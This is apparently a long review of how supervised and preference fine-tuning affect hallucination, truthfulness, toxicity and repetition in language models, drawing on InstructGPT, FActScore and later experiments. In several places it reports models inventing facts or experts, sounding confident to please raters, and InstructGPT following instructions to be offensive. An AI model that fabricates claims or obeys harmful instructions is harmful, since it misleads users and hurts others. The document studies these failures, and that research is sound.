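PPO alone made the models worse on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation. OpenAI reduced these declines by also training on ordinary pretraining text during the PPO stage. Ouyang and colleagues call this variant PPO-ptx, and it is usually what they mean by "InstructGPT". They also report results for plain PPO.

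The test prompts came from customers whose prompts were not in the training data. Contractors compared each model's answers with those of the 175-billion-parameter SFT model and scored each answer from 1 to 7. They also answered yes/no questions about whether the answer ignored the instruction, made up information, was inappropriate for a customer assistant, contained sexual or violent content, denigrated a protected class, or gave harmful advice. OpenAI had earlier asked contractors whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but dropped that question because it required too much guesswork about how people would use the answer.

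The study measures hallucination only on closed-domain tasks, such as summarising an article, where the answer should contain no information from outside the prompt. An answer that adds outside information counts as a hallucination, even if the information is true. Closed-domain tasks made up 11.8% of the test prompts.

### Results for the three kinds of model

Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the 175-billion-parameter SFT model 73.4% of the time, a gap of about one point on the Bradley–Terry scale. A second group of contractors, who had produced none of the training data, had similar preferences, so the models had not simply learned the tastes of the people who trained them.

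More specific measures appear in OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, the announcement of January 2022:

| Measure | Better if | GPT-3 | SFT | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, closed-domain tasks | lower | 0.414 | 0.078 | 0.172 |
| TruthfulQA | higher | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.413 |
| Toxicity | lower | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| Appropriate for a customer assistant | higher | 0.811 | 0.880 | 0.902 |

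Training on demonstrations produced nearly all of the reduction in hallucination, and the rate rose again after preference training, more than doubling. The score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, did not improve with demonstrations but doubled with preference training. Toxicity fell slightly after training on demonstrations and did not change after preference training. Appropriateness rose by seven points with demonstrations and by another two with preference training. Sexual content, violent content and denigration were too rare in any model's answers to show a reliable difference.

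The paper's text gives a different hallucination rate for InstructGPT, 21%, against 41% for GPT-3. The conference version by Ouyang and colleagues repeats the 21%, and neither the paper nor the announcement explains the discrepancy. On either figure, InstructGPT hallucinated about half as often as GPT-3 and more than twice as often as the SFT model. Fine-tuning on demonstrations alone had cut GPT-3's hallucinations by four-fifths, but the text compares InstructGPT only with GPT-3 and leaves the SFT result to a chart. A reader who skipped the chart could easily credit learning from preferences with halving GPT-3's hallucinations.

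### Why the two measures of truthfulness disagree

TruthfulQA's 817 short questions, such as "Can coughing effectively stop a heart attack?", come with no source text, so a model has to answer from memory. The hallucination label instead concerns whether a model keeps to a text it has been given. A model can therefore get better at avoiding popular myths while getting worse at sticking to an article.

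The TruthfulQA score also counts only answers that are both true and informative. "I have no comment" is never false, but it earns nothing. Ouyang and colleagues list the two parts separately for scores assigned by automatic judges, under several prompts. One prompt shows the model six example questions with answers. Another adds an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. These are the percentages for the largest models:

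| Prompt and measure | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | InstructGPT (PPO-ptx) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only: true | 28.4 | 51.5 | 75.5 | 71.2 |
| Examples only: true and informative | 25.1 | 27.1 | 75.2 | 68.9 |
| With "no comment" instruction: true | 43.8 | 85.2 | 94.4 | 61.0 |
| With "no comment" instruction: true and informative | 24.2 | 20.6 | 58.8 | 31.5 |

The SFT model was far more truthful than GPT-3, but much of the gain came from uninformative answers. With the "no comment" instruction, 65% of its answers were true but uninformative. None of this is visible in the announcement's TruthfulQA row, where SFT looks no better than GPT-3. Training on demonstrations had already taught the model to make fewer false statements, and preference training then taught it to give more informative answers.

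With the "no comment" instruction, plain PPO gave false answers 6% of the time, compared with 15% for the SFT model, and nearly three times as many answers that were both true and informative. This is what one would expect if the model had learned to decline the questions it would get wrong and answer the others, a difficult pattern that demonstrations can hardly include. InstructGPT (PPO-ptx) gave false answers 39% of the time under the same instruction. Plain PPO had a higher share of true answers than both SFT and PPO-ptx for every combination of prompt and model size, so the added pretraining text, rather than the preferences, probably caused InstructGPT's extra false answers here.

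The automatic scores probably exaggerate the PPO models' gains. Ouyang and colleagues thank two of TruthfulQA's creators for pointing this out in their acknowledgements. With the "no comment" instruction, the smallest PPO model scored 78.9% for true and informative answers, while a model more than a hundred times its size scored 58.8%. The small model's score more likely reflects a style of answer that the automatic judges tended to accept than greater knowledge. In human evaluations, the PPO models had a small but statistically significant advantage over GPT-3, though the smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size.

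As for the rise in hallucination, one of the printed samples suggests how it might happen. The prompt asks for a shopping list from a recipe for stuffed zucchini that gives almost no quantities. The contractor's demonstration simply lists the ingredients. InstructGPT's list has eight zucchini, a pound of ground beef and a quarter of a cup of ketchup, plus an oven temperature and a baking time, none of which is in the recipe. A shopper might well prefer that list. By the study's definition it is a hallucination, and a rater who cares most about helpfulness could reward it. (Ouyang and colleagues don't print the SFT model's answer, so this is an illustration of the mechanism and not evidence that preference training caused it.)

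### Toxicity, coherence and obedience

The toxicity row in OpenAI's table needs a correction. According to the caption, the results combine all model sizes, but the row is identical to the paper's scores for the largest models alone, when the prompt asked for a polite and respectful continuation. The test gives a model the start of a sentence, often an unpleasant one, and an automatic scorer rates the continuation. The paper also has scores without any instruction, and with an instruction to be as biased and offensive as possible:

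| Instruction (largest models) | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | InstructGPT (PPO-ptx) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.228 | 0.234 |
| Be respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.205 | 0.196 |
| Be offensive | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.427 | 0.400 |

Without an instruction, InstructGPT was as toxic as GPT-3, but it responded more strongly to being told how to behave. The difference in toxicity between the offensive and respectful conditions was 0.05 for GPT-3, 0.06 for SFT and 0.20 for InstructGPT, so the demonstrations hardly affected it and preference training more than tripled it. The pattern is even stronger in the 6-billion-parameter models and faint in the smallest. This stronger response is the study's clearest case of behaviour that is new in the weak sense of being more frequent, but it does not show that the model learned to be harmless. Ouyang and colleagues name obedience to harmful instructions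 as perhaps the greatest limitation of their models.

Human raters then judged how the largest GPT-3, SFT and InstructGPT models continued 1,729 of these sentence openings, with and without the respectful instruction. They scored each continuation's toxicity, both overall and relative to its opening, and how plausibly it continued the text, and they ranked the continuations from best to worst. InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 when told to be respectful and about the same otherwise, which matches the automatic scores. The SFT model was the least toxic, but its continuations were also the least coherent, and raters liked them least.

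Ouyang and colleagues suggest that the SFT model may have been writing very short or degenerate text. Very short text is unlikely to be toxic. If the model was writing this way, its low toxicity is weak evidence that it had learned to avoid toxic content, and the preference stage was partly repairing a model that had stopped writing full, coherent text. Short or degenerate output may also explain the SFT model's remarkably low hallucination rate.

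### What else differed between the stages

Answer length could explain much of the hallucination result. The contractors' demonstrations were short. For prompts that contractors wrote, which made up most of the set, the demonstrations had a median length of 18 tokens and a mean of 38. The hallucination label applies to a whole answer, so a longer answer is more likely to receive it. If every sentence had the same fixed chance of containing an invention, making an SFT model's answers 2.3 times as long would raise its hallucination rate from 7.8% to 17.2%. Ouyang and colleagues report no answer lengths for their models, so the paper doesn't show whether this happened. Counting inventions per sentence would have separated the effect of length from a change in how often the models invent things.

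PPO also started from a different SFT model than the one people rated. The rated model had made 16 passes over the demonstrations, while the starting model had made two, with 10% pretraining text mixed in. This breaks the first condition of a fair staged comparison, and it could affect hallucination in particular, because a model that has seen the same terse, literal answers 16 times may copy that style more closely than one that has seen them twice. Some of the rise in hallucination from 7.8% to 17.2% could therefore have been present before preference training started, but the paper has no hallucination rate for the starting model.

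OpenAI selected the rated SFT model partly by its reward-model score, because that score predicted human ratings better than the supervised loss did. The SFT baseline had therefore already benefited a little from the comparison data, which if anything makes InstructGPT's 73.4% win rate against it more impressive.

The second stage used rankings for 33,000 additional prompts, and training the largest InstructGPT model took about 12 times as much computation as training the largest SFT model. Contractors wrote 89% of the demonstration prompts, whereas customers wrote 80% of the comparison prompts and all of the PPO prompts. The test prompts also came from customers, so the second stage prepared the model for them much better than the first. Closed-domain tasks were more common among the demonstrations (27%) than among the comparisons (19%), though, which may have given SFT an advantage in keeping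 to a source text. OpenAI didn't train a supervised model on demonstrations for the same 33,000 prompts, which would have been the obvious control.

While contractors were producing training data, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, it reversed the order. The reward model therefore learned from people who had been told to tolerate made-up information if it helped the user. The reversal should not have affected the hallucination label much directly, because that label is a plain yes or no. But the increase in hallucination may be a consequence of what OpenAI asked its raters to reward during training, and other instructions could have produced a decrease.

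The change of priorities also makes the overall win rate harder to interpret. InstructGPT won 73.4% of comparisons under guidelines that favoured truthful answers, despite its higher hallucination rate. This is less surprising because closed-domain tasks were a small part of the test, and a much more helpful answer could still win under the guidelines if it was only slightly less truthful and the stakes were low.

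Finally, pooling the model sizes hides large differences between them. With the six example questions, InstructGPT's TruthfulQA score on the automatic measure was 28.5% at the smallest size, barely above SFT's 26.7%, but 68.9% at the largest, far above SFT's 27.1%. OpenAI pooled the sizes for the yes/no labels because it had too few ratings to report each size separately.

### Was any of it undemonstrated?

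InstructGPT could answer questions about computer code and sometimes followed instructions in other languages, though it often replied in English. Code and languages other than English were very rare in the fine-tuning data, and Ouyang and colleagues present these abilities as a sign that the model had generalised the idea of following instructions. But they give examples without counts and compare InstructGPT only with GPT-3, so the SFT model may have been able to do the same.

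Excessive hedging is a better candidate for something learned from preferences. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict it accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this is partly because they told contractors to reward epistemic humility. Contractors may then have favoured answers that hedged, and the reward model learned that preference. If they are right, the model learned to sound humble without learning when humility was appropriate. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it replied that there was no clear answer, then described what "some experts" believe about the benefits. It invented those experts, and the cautious opening makes them more convincing. But these samples are hand-picked, and without a count of hedged answers from the SFT model, the explanation remains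 a guess.

OpenAI argued that the whole procedure "unlocked" abilities GPT-3 already had, because fine-tuning used less than 2% of the computation and data of pretraining. That small share is a fair reason to doubt that fine-tuning taught the model much about the world. But it is weak evidence that the model's behaviour changed little, since a small amount of training can greatly change what a model does with its knowledge.

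### Other human-rated comparisons

An earlier OpenAI study suggests that preference training does not necessarily make a model less faithful to its source. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts, first on summaries written by the posters and then with a reward model and PPO. Raters preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model's summaries to the posters' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times the size. RLHF also improved raters' separate scores for coverage, accuracy and coherence, with the largest gain in coverage.

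Every prompt in that study was a closed-domain task, so its accuracy scores are the nearest equivalent to InstructGPT's hallucination label. They improved, while InstructGPT's hallucination rate got worse. This could partly reflect the measures themselves, since a seven-point accuracy score can rise even if a few more summaries contain a small invention. But the difference more likely comes from what the raters were judging. Raters comparing summaries had reason to penalise inventions, because a summary that misreports a post is a bad summary. Raters judging OpenAI's much wider mix of customer requests, with helpfulness first, had less reason to do so.

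Nobody appears to have published comparable stage-by-stage human ratings for a model from 2025 or 2026. Researchers now often use a language model as the judge, as Swamy and colleagues did with GPT-4o. This is cheaper and makes it practical to test many more model versions, but a judge model, like TruthfulQA's automatic scorers, can reward an answer's style instead of its content. To find out whether preference training itself increases hallucination, researchers would need to rate the exact supervised model that preference training started from, control for length, and vary what raters are told to prioritize.

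## Experiments on made-up facts

InstructGPT's evaluation used a yes-or-no label for whether an answer contained made-up information, so it could not show whether a model made things up more often or just wrote longer answers. Later researchers have mostly counted individual claims, which removes this problem but lets a model improve its score by saying less.

### Counting claims

Most of the experiments below use a measure from *FActScore* by Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023). They split an answer into atomic facts, which are short statements with one piece of information each, and check every one against a chosen source. Whole sentences are too coarse a unit, since 40% of ChatGPT's sentences in their data mixed supported and unsupported facts. If $\mathcal{A}_y$ is the list of claims in answer $y$ and $\mathcal{C}$ is the source, then

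$$\mathrm{FActScore} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}_y|}\sum_{a\in\mathcal{A}_y}\mathbb{1}\big[\mathcal{C}\text{ supports }a\big]\;\Big|\;\text{the model answers prompt }x\right]$$

Min and colleagues asked language models for biographies and checked the claims against Wikipedia. Human checking cost $4 per biography, so they also built an automatic version in which a language model compares each claim with retrieved passages. Its error rate was below 2%. A true claim that Wikipedia doesn't mention counts as unsupported, and the average excludes refusals.

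FActScore measures only precision, the share of stated claims that are right. A biography with 8 right claims out of 10 scores 80%, and one with 21 right out of 30 scores 70%. The second has 13 more right claims and 7 more errors. Which one is better for a reader depends on whether the reader can check the details, but the first gets the higher score either way.

The second model's lower score may reflect the length of its biography rather than a greater tendency to invent facts. All three systems that Min and colleagues rated in 2023 made more errors later in a biography than at the start, probably because common facts such as nationality come first and early mistakes lead to further ones. The longer biography may also have had 8 correct claims in its first 10, followed by 13 in the next 20, in which case the two models would have tied if the second had stopped after ten claims.

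### Comparing models at equal coverage

Lee's *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (November 2026) turned this idea into a test for models that describe images. The objects in an image form a fixed list, so researchers can count the real objects a caption leaves out as well as the false ones it names. Lee examined four public versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model, that other groups had preference-trained to stop naming objects that weren't there. The training worked, but the models also named fewer real objects. On 500 images, recall (the share of real objects named) fell from 80.5% to between 65.1% and 76.2%.

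Lee then asked how much of the improvement the original model could achieve just by stopping sooner. A caption ends when the model chooses an end-of-sequence token, so adding a constant to that token's score at every step makes the model stop earlier. Lee raised the constant until the original model's recall matched that of each preference-trained version. The hallucination rate here is the share of object mentions that name something absent from the image.

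| Preference-trained version | Fall in hallucination rate (points) | Fall at equal recall (95% interval) | Share of the gain left |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | 10.99 | 4.25 (2.62 to 6.07) | 39% |
| CHAIR-DPO | 10.49 | 2.39 (0.97 to 4.13) | 23% |
| CSR | 8.90 | 1.28 (−0.03 to 2.75) | 14% |
| HA-DPO | 2.32 | −1.49 (−4.40 to 1.30) | none detectable |

On a second set of 500 images, RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR kept between 26% and 42% of their gains, with every interval above zero. Preference training therefore made these three models more accurate, but most of the apparent gain came from naming fewer things. The proportions differed on another benchmark, where RLAIF-V kept 80% of its gain and CSR kept none.

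Controlling for length would have missed most of this. RLAIF-V's captions averaged 93 words and named 2.2 kinds of object, while the original model's averaged 90 words and named 3.2. When Lee forced RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR to write longer captions, they recovered only 2% to 9% of the lost recall and mostly mentioned the same objects again. The models had learned to stick to a smaller set of objects rather than to stop early.

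Lee tested only one small model with one prompt. The method is also hard to apply to text because nobody can list everything true that an answer might have included. Raw counts of right and wrong claims are a rough substitute. If a model makes more right claims and fewer wrong ones after training, the drop in wrong claims can't be explained by the model saying less.

### Why imitation might teach invention

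In a 2023 talk reported by The Decoder, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman gave an influential account of how fine-tuning can teach a model to make things up. He argued that a pretrained network contains something like a graph of facts, and that fine-tuning teaches it a procedure for reading answers from the graph. A demonstration that gives "Sci-Fi" as the genre of *Star Wars* teaches the model to look up a fact it has and state it. But if a demonstration gives "Solo" as the title of the film about Han Solo, and that film was not in the pretraining data, the model learns to produce a plausible title without looking it up, even though the demonstration is correct. Similarly, a demonstration that says "I don't know" can teach a model to withhold a fact it has learned.

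Human writers can't easily avoid this because they don't know what the model knows. Training on a stronger model's answers has the same drawback, because those answers rely on knowledge the smaller model lacks. Like Goldberg, Schulman would use reinforcement learning to teach the model when to express doubt.

Goldberg made the argument stronger. When supervised training gives a model an answer it doesn't know, the model can either memorise that one answer, which does little good, or generalise from it and learn to make things up. In reinforcement learning, made-up answers are usually wrong and score badly, so the model should eventually stop giving them. Goldberg says that this argument "provably holds", but it requires a scorer that can recognise made-up answers and a reward that penalises a wrong answer more than an admission of ignorance. Schulman doubted that RLHF met these conditions,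 because raters often lack the information to check a claim and tend to approve of whatever sounds right, and a ranking doesn't show how much worse the losing answer was.

Readers of Goldberg's post raised two good objections. The first was that InstructGPT's supervised model had hallucinated less than its preference-trained successor, which seems to contradict the prediction. But that result came from tasks where the prompt supplied the facts, and Schulman's argument is about answering from memory. The second was that fine-tuning usually changes all of a network's weights, so a demonstration might teach the model the missing fact rather than teach it to guess, and only experiments can show which happens.

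Those experiments largely support the claim that imitating unknown answers teaches invention. They don't support the claim that only reinforcement learning can prevent it.

### Unfamiliar examples under SFT and reinforcement learning

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, measured how unfamiliar each trivia question was to the pretrained Llama 2 7B by sampling 12 answers and counting the wrong ones. They then fine-tuned three copies of the model on demonstrations. The first was trained on the true answer to every question, and it answered wrongly more often as test questions became less familiar. The second was trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, and it gave that reply more often as test questions became less familiar. The third was trained on the same number of "I don't know" answers, assigned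 to questions at random, and how often it gave that reply was unrelated to how familiar the test question was.

SFT can therefore teach a model to admit ignorance on the questions it would get wrong, as long as somebody tests the model to find those questions before writing the demonstrations. Including many admissions of ignorance isn't enough if they are paired with questions the model can answer correctly.

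Kang and colleagues explain the result as a kind of blind guessing. When a model has no useful associations for a question, it can still reduce its training loss by learning what answers to unfamiliar questions generally look like. They checked this with multiple-choice data in which the answer to every unfamiliar question was B or C, half the time each. On unfamiliar test questions, the model's predictions moved towards the same even split.

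They found the same dependence on the training signal in reinforcement learning. Using PPO, they gave a reward of +2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one, and set the reward for abstaining at either −3 or 0. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected reward for answering is

$$2p - 3(1-p) = 5p - 3$$

When abstaining also scores −3, answering has the higher expected reward at any $p$ above zero. When abstaining scores 0, answering has the higher expected reward only if $p$ is above 60%. After reinforcement learning, models trained with the first reward guessed on unfamiliar questions and those trained with the second abstained, so the score for abstaining determined whether the models made up answers.

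Kang and colleagues then moved to biographies and plot summaries, where they used answers labelled by FActScore to train a reward model to give +2 for each true fact and −3 for each false one. They trained one version on answers from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model with wider knowledge, and the other on Llama 2's own answers. The table gives the average share of true facts after training.

| Training | Biographies | Plots |
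|---|---|---|
| SFT | 47% | 45% |
| SFT, then PPO with the reward model trained on GPT-3.5's answers | 53% | 54% |
| SFT, then PPO with the reward model trained on Llama 2's answers | 64% | 80% |

The two PPO models produced about the same number of true facts, so the gap in made-up facts between them didn't come from one model giving less information. That gap is also larger than the one between the SFT model and the weaker PPO model. GPT-3.5's answers include true facts that a model based on Llama 2 can't check, and a reward model that learns to score those facts highly will score unfamiliar claims highly in general. Llama 2's own answers about unfamiliar subjects are mostly wrong, so a reward model trained on them learns to give unfamiliar claims low scores.

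The answers about *Sam and Friends*, an early puppet show, illustrate the change. The SFT model described Sam as a small, yellow, furry dog who lived with a boy named Jimmy. The better PPO model called the show a series of short films featuring puppets, which is wrong only about the short films. The rewards measured factual accuracy and involved no human preferences, so this was not ordinary RLHF.

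### Better text, worse models

*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) compared sources of training text for both SFT and DPO. In a pilot, Llama-2 7B wrote biographies of 500 people, once from memory and once with retrieved documents. Retrieval raised its FActScore from 39.1 to 55.4, so the biographies written with retrieval looked like better training text. Lin and colleagues then tested the fine-tuned models on 183 other people, without retrieval.

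| Llama-2 7B | Training text | FActScore | Right claims | Wrong claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | none | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| SFT | its own biographies | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| SFT | retrieved biographies | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO | its own, ranked by FActScore | 41.6 | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO | retrieved preferred to its own | 23.5 | 12.7 | 34.9 |

More accurate demonstrations produced a less accurate model, as Schulman's argument predicts, though the difference was small (2.2 points on 183 people). With DPO, the choice of source made a difference of 18 points. Compared with SFT on the retrieved text, DPO with that text as the preferred response led the model to make about ten more claims per biography but fewer correct ones.

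The DPO loss may explain this. It rewards whatever distinguishes the preferred answers from the rejected ones, and the distinguishing facts are different for every person. The retrieved biographies probably shared a denser, more specific style, which the model could copy without having the facts.

DPO on the model's own ranked biographies produced more right claims and fewer wrong ones than SFT on the model's own text, so the gain passes the rough test of coverage. Some of the gain may come from fitting the metric, because Lin and colleagues used FActScore both to choose the training pairs and to grade the results. They also didn't run SFT on only the top-ranked biographies, so the pilot can't separate the effect of selecting good answers from the effect of learning from bad ones.

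Their full-scale experiment was closer to normal practice. They trained Llama-2 70B on 3,200 demonstrations by people, had the resulting model judge how well its own answers followed instructions, and used those judgments for DPO. The DPO model won 72.9% of comparisons with the SFT model. They tested factual accuracy on biographies and on two sets of more general questions, Alpaca Fact and FAVA.

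| Test | FActScore, SFT | FActScore, DPO | Right / wrong claims, SFT | Right / wrong claims, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 44.7 | 42.3 | 21.1 / 26.8 | 24.6 / 35.0 |
| Alpaca Fact | 38.6 | 41.6 | 16.7 / 29.0 | 22.9 / 34.6 |
| FAVA | 54.4 | 52.9 | 21.2 / 25.8 | 28.1 / 26.8 |

Lin and colleagues conclude that standard preference training encourages hallucination. It did increase the number of wrong claims on all three tests, but right claims rose too, and the balance differed a good deal between tests. On biographies, DPO added 3.5 right claims and 8.2 wrong ones. On FAVA, it added 6.9 right claims and only 1.0 wrong, yet the FActScore fell. This can happen because FActScore averages the share of right claims in each answer, so a short answer counts as much as a long one. When all the FAVA claims are pooled, the share of right ones rose from 45% to 51%.

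DPO also made answers 22% longer on biographies and more than 60% longer on the general questions. Wrong claims per unit of length therefore rose slightly on biographies and fell on the other two tests. The judge's preference for detail seems to explain most of the extra errors, and detail did the most harm where the model had the least knowledge.

SFT had lowered the accuracy of the biographies more than DPO did. The pretrained model, prompted with five examples, scored 53.1, with 15.3 right claims and 13.5 wrong ones. SFT on the human demonstrations added 5.8 right claims and 13.3 wrong ones. About 30% of these added claims were right, almost the same share as among the claims DPO added later. Both stages seem to have trained the model to write more about people it had learned little about.

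Preference training could also reverse the effect. When Lin and colleagues ranked answers only by factual accuracy, DPO cut wrong claims on Alpaca Fact from 29.0 to 19.0, while right claims rose slightly from 16.7 to 17.5. But raters' usual preferences work against accuracy, and this model won only 40.8% of comparisons with the ordinary DPO model. A model trained on both kinds of preference, after SFT partly on the model's own text, won 51.2% and had a higher FActScore than the ordinary DPO model on all three tests.

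### Demonstrations that match the model's knowledge

If unknown facts in the demonstrations cause a model to make things up, removing them should help without any preference training. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues tested this in *Stick to What You Know* (August 2026), using Qwen 3 4B and 3,468 human-written demonstrations. Their method, Recall Rewrite, breaks each demonstration into claims and asks the pretrained model five differently worded questions about each claim, twice each. If too few of the replies agree with the claim, or too many contradict it, another model rewrites the demonstration without that claim. About 79% of the factual claims remained.

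They compared this with two earlier ideas. One was Lin and colleagues' approach of replacing factual demonstrations with the model's own answers. The other, which Wu and colleagues proposed in 2025, drops claims to which the model gives a low probability. These are the results for biographies of 500 people, with the counts of unsupported claims worked out from the reported shares:

| Demonstrations | Refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Share supported |
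|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 5,061 | about 9,000 | 36.0% |
| The model's own text | 6 | 5,066 | about 9,800 | 34.0% |
| Low-probability claims removed | 3 | 5,043 | about 6,100 | 45.1% |
| Unrecalled claims removed (Recall Rewrite) | 252 | 2,561 | about 2,000 | 56.2% |

Training on the model's own text gave no improvement. The model can already produce such text, but it is full of errors, and training on it may reinforce them. Removing low-probability claims from the demonstrations worked much better, yielding almost exactly as many supported claims as the original demonstrations did and a third fewer unsupported ones. Supervised training alone can therefore reduce made-up claims without reducing the number of supported ones.

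Recall Rewrite had the highest share of supported claims, but the model refused to write half of the biographies. Becker and colleagues count a refusal as fully supported when they calculate FActScore, so Recall Rewrite scores 76.4%, against 34.1% for the original demonstrations. Under Min and colleagues' definition, which leaves refusals out, the scores would be about 52% and 34%, a gain that is still substantial but less than half as large.

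Their most direct test of Schulman's argument varied the proportion of claims in the training answers that the model already knew. All three training sets had the same prompts, with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. When the model knew every claim in the answers, it refused 214 of the 500 biography requests, and 51.8% of the claims it made were supported. When half the claims were unknown, it refused 13 requests, and 39.5% of its claims were supported. When all were unknown, it refused 4, and 39.1% were supported. The 302 refusals thus had a large effect when the answers stayed within the model's knowledge, and almost none when half or all of their claims were unknown. Oddly, going from half unknown to all unknown made little difference. The number of claims per answer also changed, and the test used a single small model, so the exact shape of the relationship is uncertain.

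Becker and colleagues also tested OLMo 3 7B Instruct, an open model whose developers released a checkpoint after each training stage. Between SFT and DPO, refusals on the biographies rose from 9 to 200. Although the DPO model wrote far fewer biographies, its supported claims rose from 4,638 to 5,230, while its unsupported claims fell from about 10,500 to 6,200. This is the best evidence in these experiments that a standard preference stage can teach a model to decline mainly where it would have made up facts. However, on a test with a wider range of subjects, supported claims rose by 9% and unsupported ones by 17%, so the improvement wasn't general. The checkpoints also don't show whether the preference data contained refusals that the model could copy.

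### Abstention and calibration

To check whether their models refused the right questions, Becker and colleagues used a test in which half the questions were about invented concepts, much like "torsalplexity". The model trained on the original demonstrations refused 44% of the invented-concept questions, and the Recall Rewrite model refused 66%. But refusals of ordinary questions also rose, from about 12% to 27%. Overall accuracy rose only from 66% to 70%, so most of the change was a greater tendency to refuse any question.

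Abstaining well depends on calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Under Kang and colleagues' second reward, a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 60%, so it has to recognise which questions meet that threshold. Schulman thought that models could do this for simple questions, and Kang and colleagues describe models' predictions as moderately calibrated in general. The experiments show that preference training can change when a model abstains, but not whether it improves the model's estimate of its chance of being right, because none of them measured calibration before and after the training.

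### Method or data

Few of these experiments give SFT and a preference method the same examples. Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues did so in *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (June 2026) for code completion, where a model fills a gap in a program and may call functions or use variables that don't exist. For each gap, the preferred answer was the developer's real code, and the rejected one was a plausible mistake written by a stronger model. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on about 100,000 such pairs and counted how often its completions exactly matched the real code.

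| Training | Uses rejected answers | Exact match | After cutting extra lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 42.9% | 48.8% |
| SFT on preferred answers | no | 61.7% | 61.8% |
| ORPO | yes | 62.4% | 62.4% |
| DPO | yes | 24.2% | 25.8% |

ORPO is a preference method that adds a penalty on the rejected answer to the supervised loss. It scored 0.7 points higher than plain SFT, so the rejected answers added almost nothing. About a third of SFT's gain came from learning where to stop, since cutting extra lines from the untrained model's completions raised its score by nearly six points.

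Erfanian and colleagues suggest that SFT did so well because they selected training examples with difficult mistakes, but their main training set didn't use that filter. A simpler explanation is that the surrounding code contains most of the facts the model needs. Imitation then doesn't require the model to state things it can't know, and a single correct answer provides nearly all the useful information. Erfanian and colleagues also attribute DPO's collapse to its tendency to write past the gap, but cutting the extra lines recovered only 1.6 points of exact match, so there must have been other problems. Because the DPO model did far worse than it did before training, its results are poor evidence about preference methods in general.

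Across these experiments, the content of the training signal usually mattered more than whether it came as demonstrations or preferences. Kang and colleagues trained models to guess or to abstain using either SFT or PPO. In Lin and colleagues' pilot, DPO gave both the best result and the worst. The method still matters, because a badly chosen source that did only slight harm under SFT did more harm under DPO.

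The successful methods all used information about what the model being trained knew. Kang and colleagues and Becker and colleagues questioned the model before training, while Lin and colleagues checked its answers against Wikipedia. Preference training normally gets this information from the model's own answers, but that helps only if the judge can spot mistakes and counts them against the answer. In ordinary preference data, the judge may simply prefer a detailed, confident biography.

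## Experiments on repetition, variety and unfamiliar prompts

Researchers can measure repetition from a model's output alone, but the word covers three different problems. A model can loop, writing the same phrase over and over within one answer. It can give nearly the same answer whenever someone repeats a question. It can also answer different questions in much the same way. Preference training can reduce looping while making a model's answers to any one prompt more alike, so whether it increases repetition depends on which problem researchers measure.

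### Measuring loops and variety

The simplest measure of looping uses n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive words. For an answer $y$, the repeated-n-gram rate is

$$\mathrm{rep}_n(y) = 1 - \frac{\text{number of distinct } n\text{-grams in } y}{\text{total number of } n\text{-grams in } y}$$

The sentence "I am sure that I am sure that I am sure" has 10 pairs of neighbouring words, but only four are distinct ("I am", "am sure", "sure that" and "that I"), so its repetition rate is 1 − 4/10, or 60%. Four of its eight 4-grams (runs of four words) are distinct, for a rate of 50%. Ordinary prose often repeats pairs such as "of the" but seldom repeats a run of four words, so repeated 4-grams are a better sign of a loop.

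Measuring variety requires several answers. Let $O_i$ be the set of answers that a model gives to prompt $i$, let $O_i[1]$ be the first of them, and let $D$ be any score for how much the texts in a set differ. With $N$ prompts, Kirk and colleagues define

$$\text{variety per prompt} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D(O_i), \qquad \text{variety across prompts} = D\big(\{O_1[1], \dots, O_N[1]\}\big)$$

They use three versions of $D$. The first measures variety in wording by counting the distinct n-grams in the set and adjusting for length. The second measures variety in content. It uses Sentence-BERT, a network that converts texts into vectors so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors, and subtracts the average similarity from one. The third measures logical variety, using a model that classifies whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. More contradictions and fewer implications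 give a higher score.

These scores can change independently. "The poster lost his job" and "My boss fired me" differ completely in wording but hardly at all in content. Stopping loops may also do nothing for variety. *Antislop* (2025) gives the example of DRY, a sampling method that reliably prevents loops within one answer but can't detect a phrase that a model overuses across many answers.

### Why models loop

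Likelihood training teaches a model to continue text that other people wrote. Such text includes refrains, lists and forms, so when a phrase has appeared three times in a row, a fourth is often a good prediction. A model that has learned this pattern will also apply it to its own output. *Jais 3* (2026), the technical report on a family of Arabic-centred models, explains that each repetition of a passage makes the next one more probable.

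This feedback makes a large difference. As an invented example, suppose a model has a 50% chance of leaving a loop after each repetition. It will still be in the loop after ten repetitions only 0.1% of the time. If the chance of leaving instead halves each time, from 50% to 25% to 12.5% and so on, the model has a 29% chance of never leaving. Always choosing the most probable token is worse, because once repetition is the most probable continuation, there is no randomness to break the loop. SFT does not directly correct this, because the model is never trained on contexts that contain its own loops.

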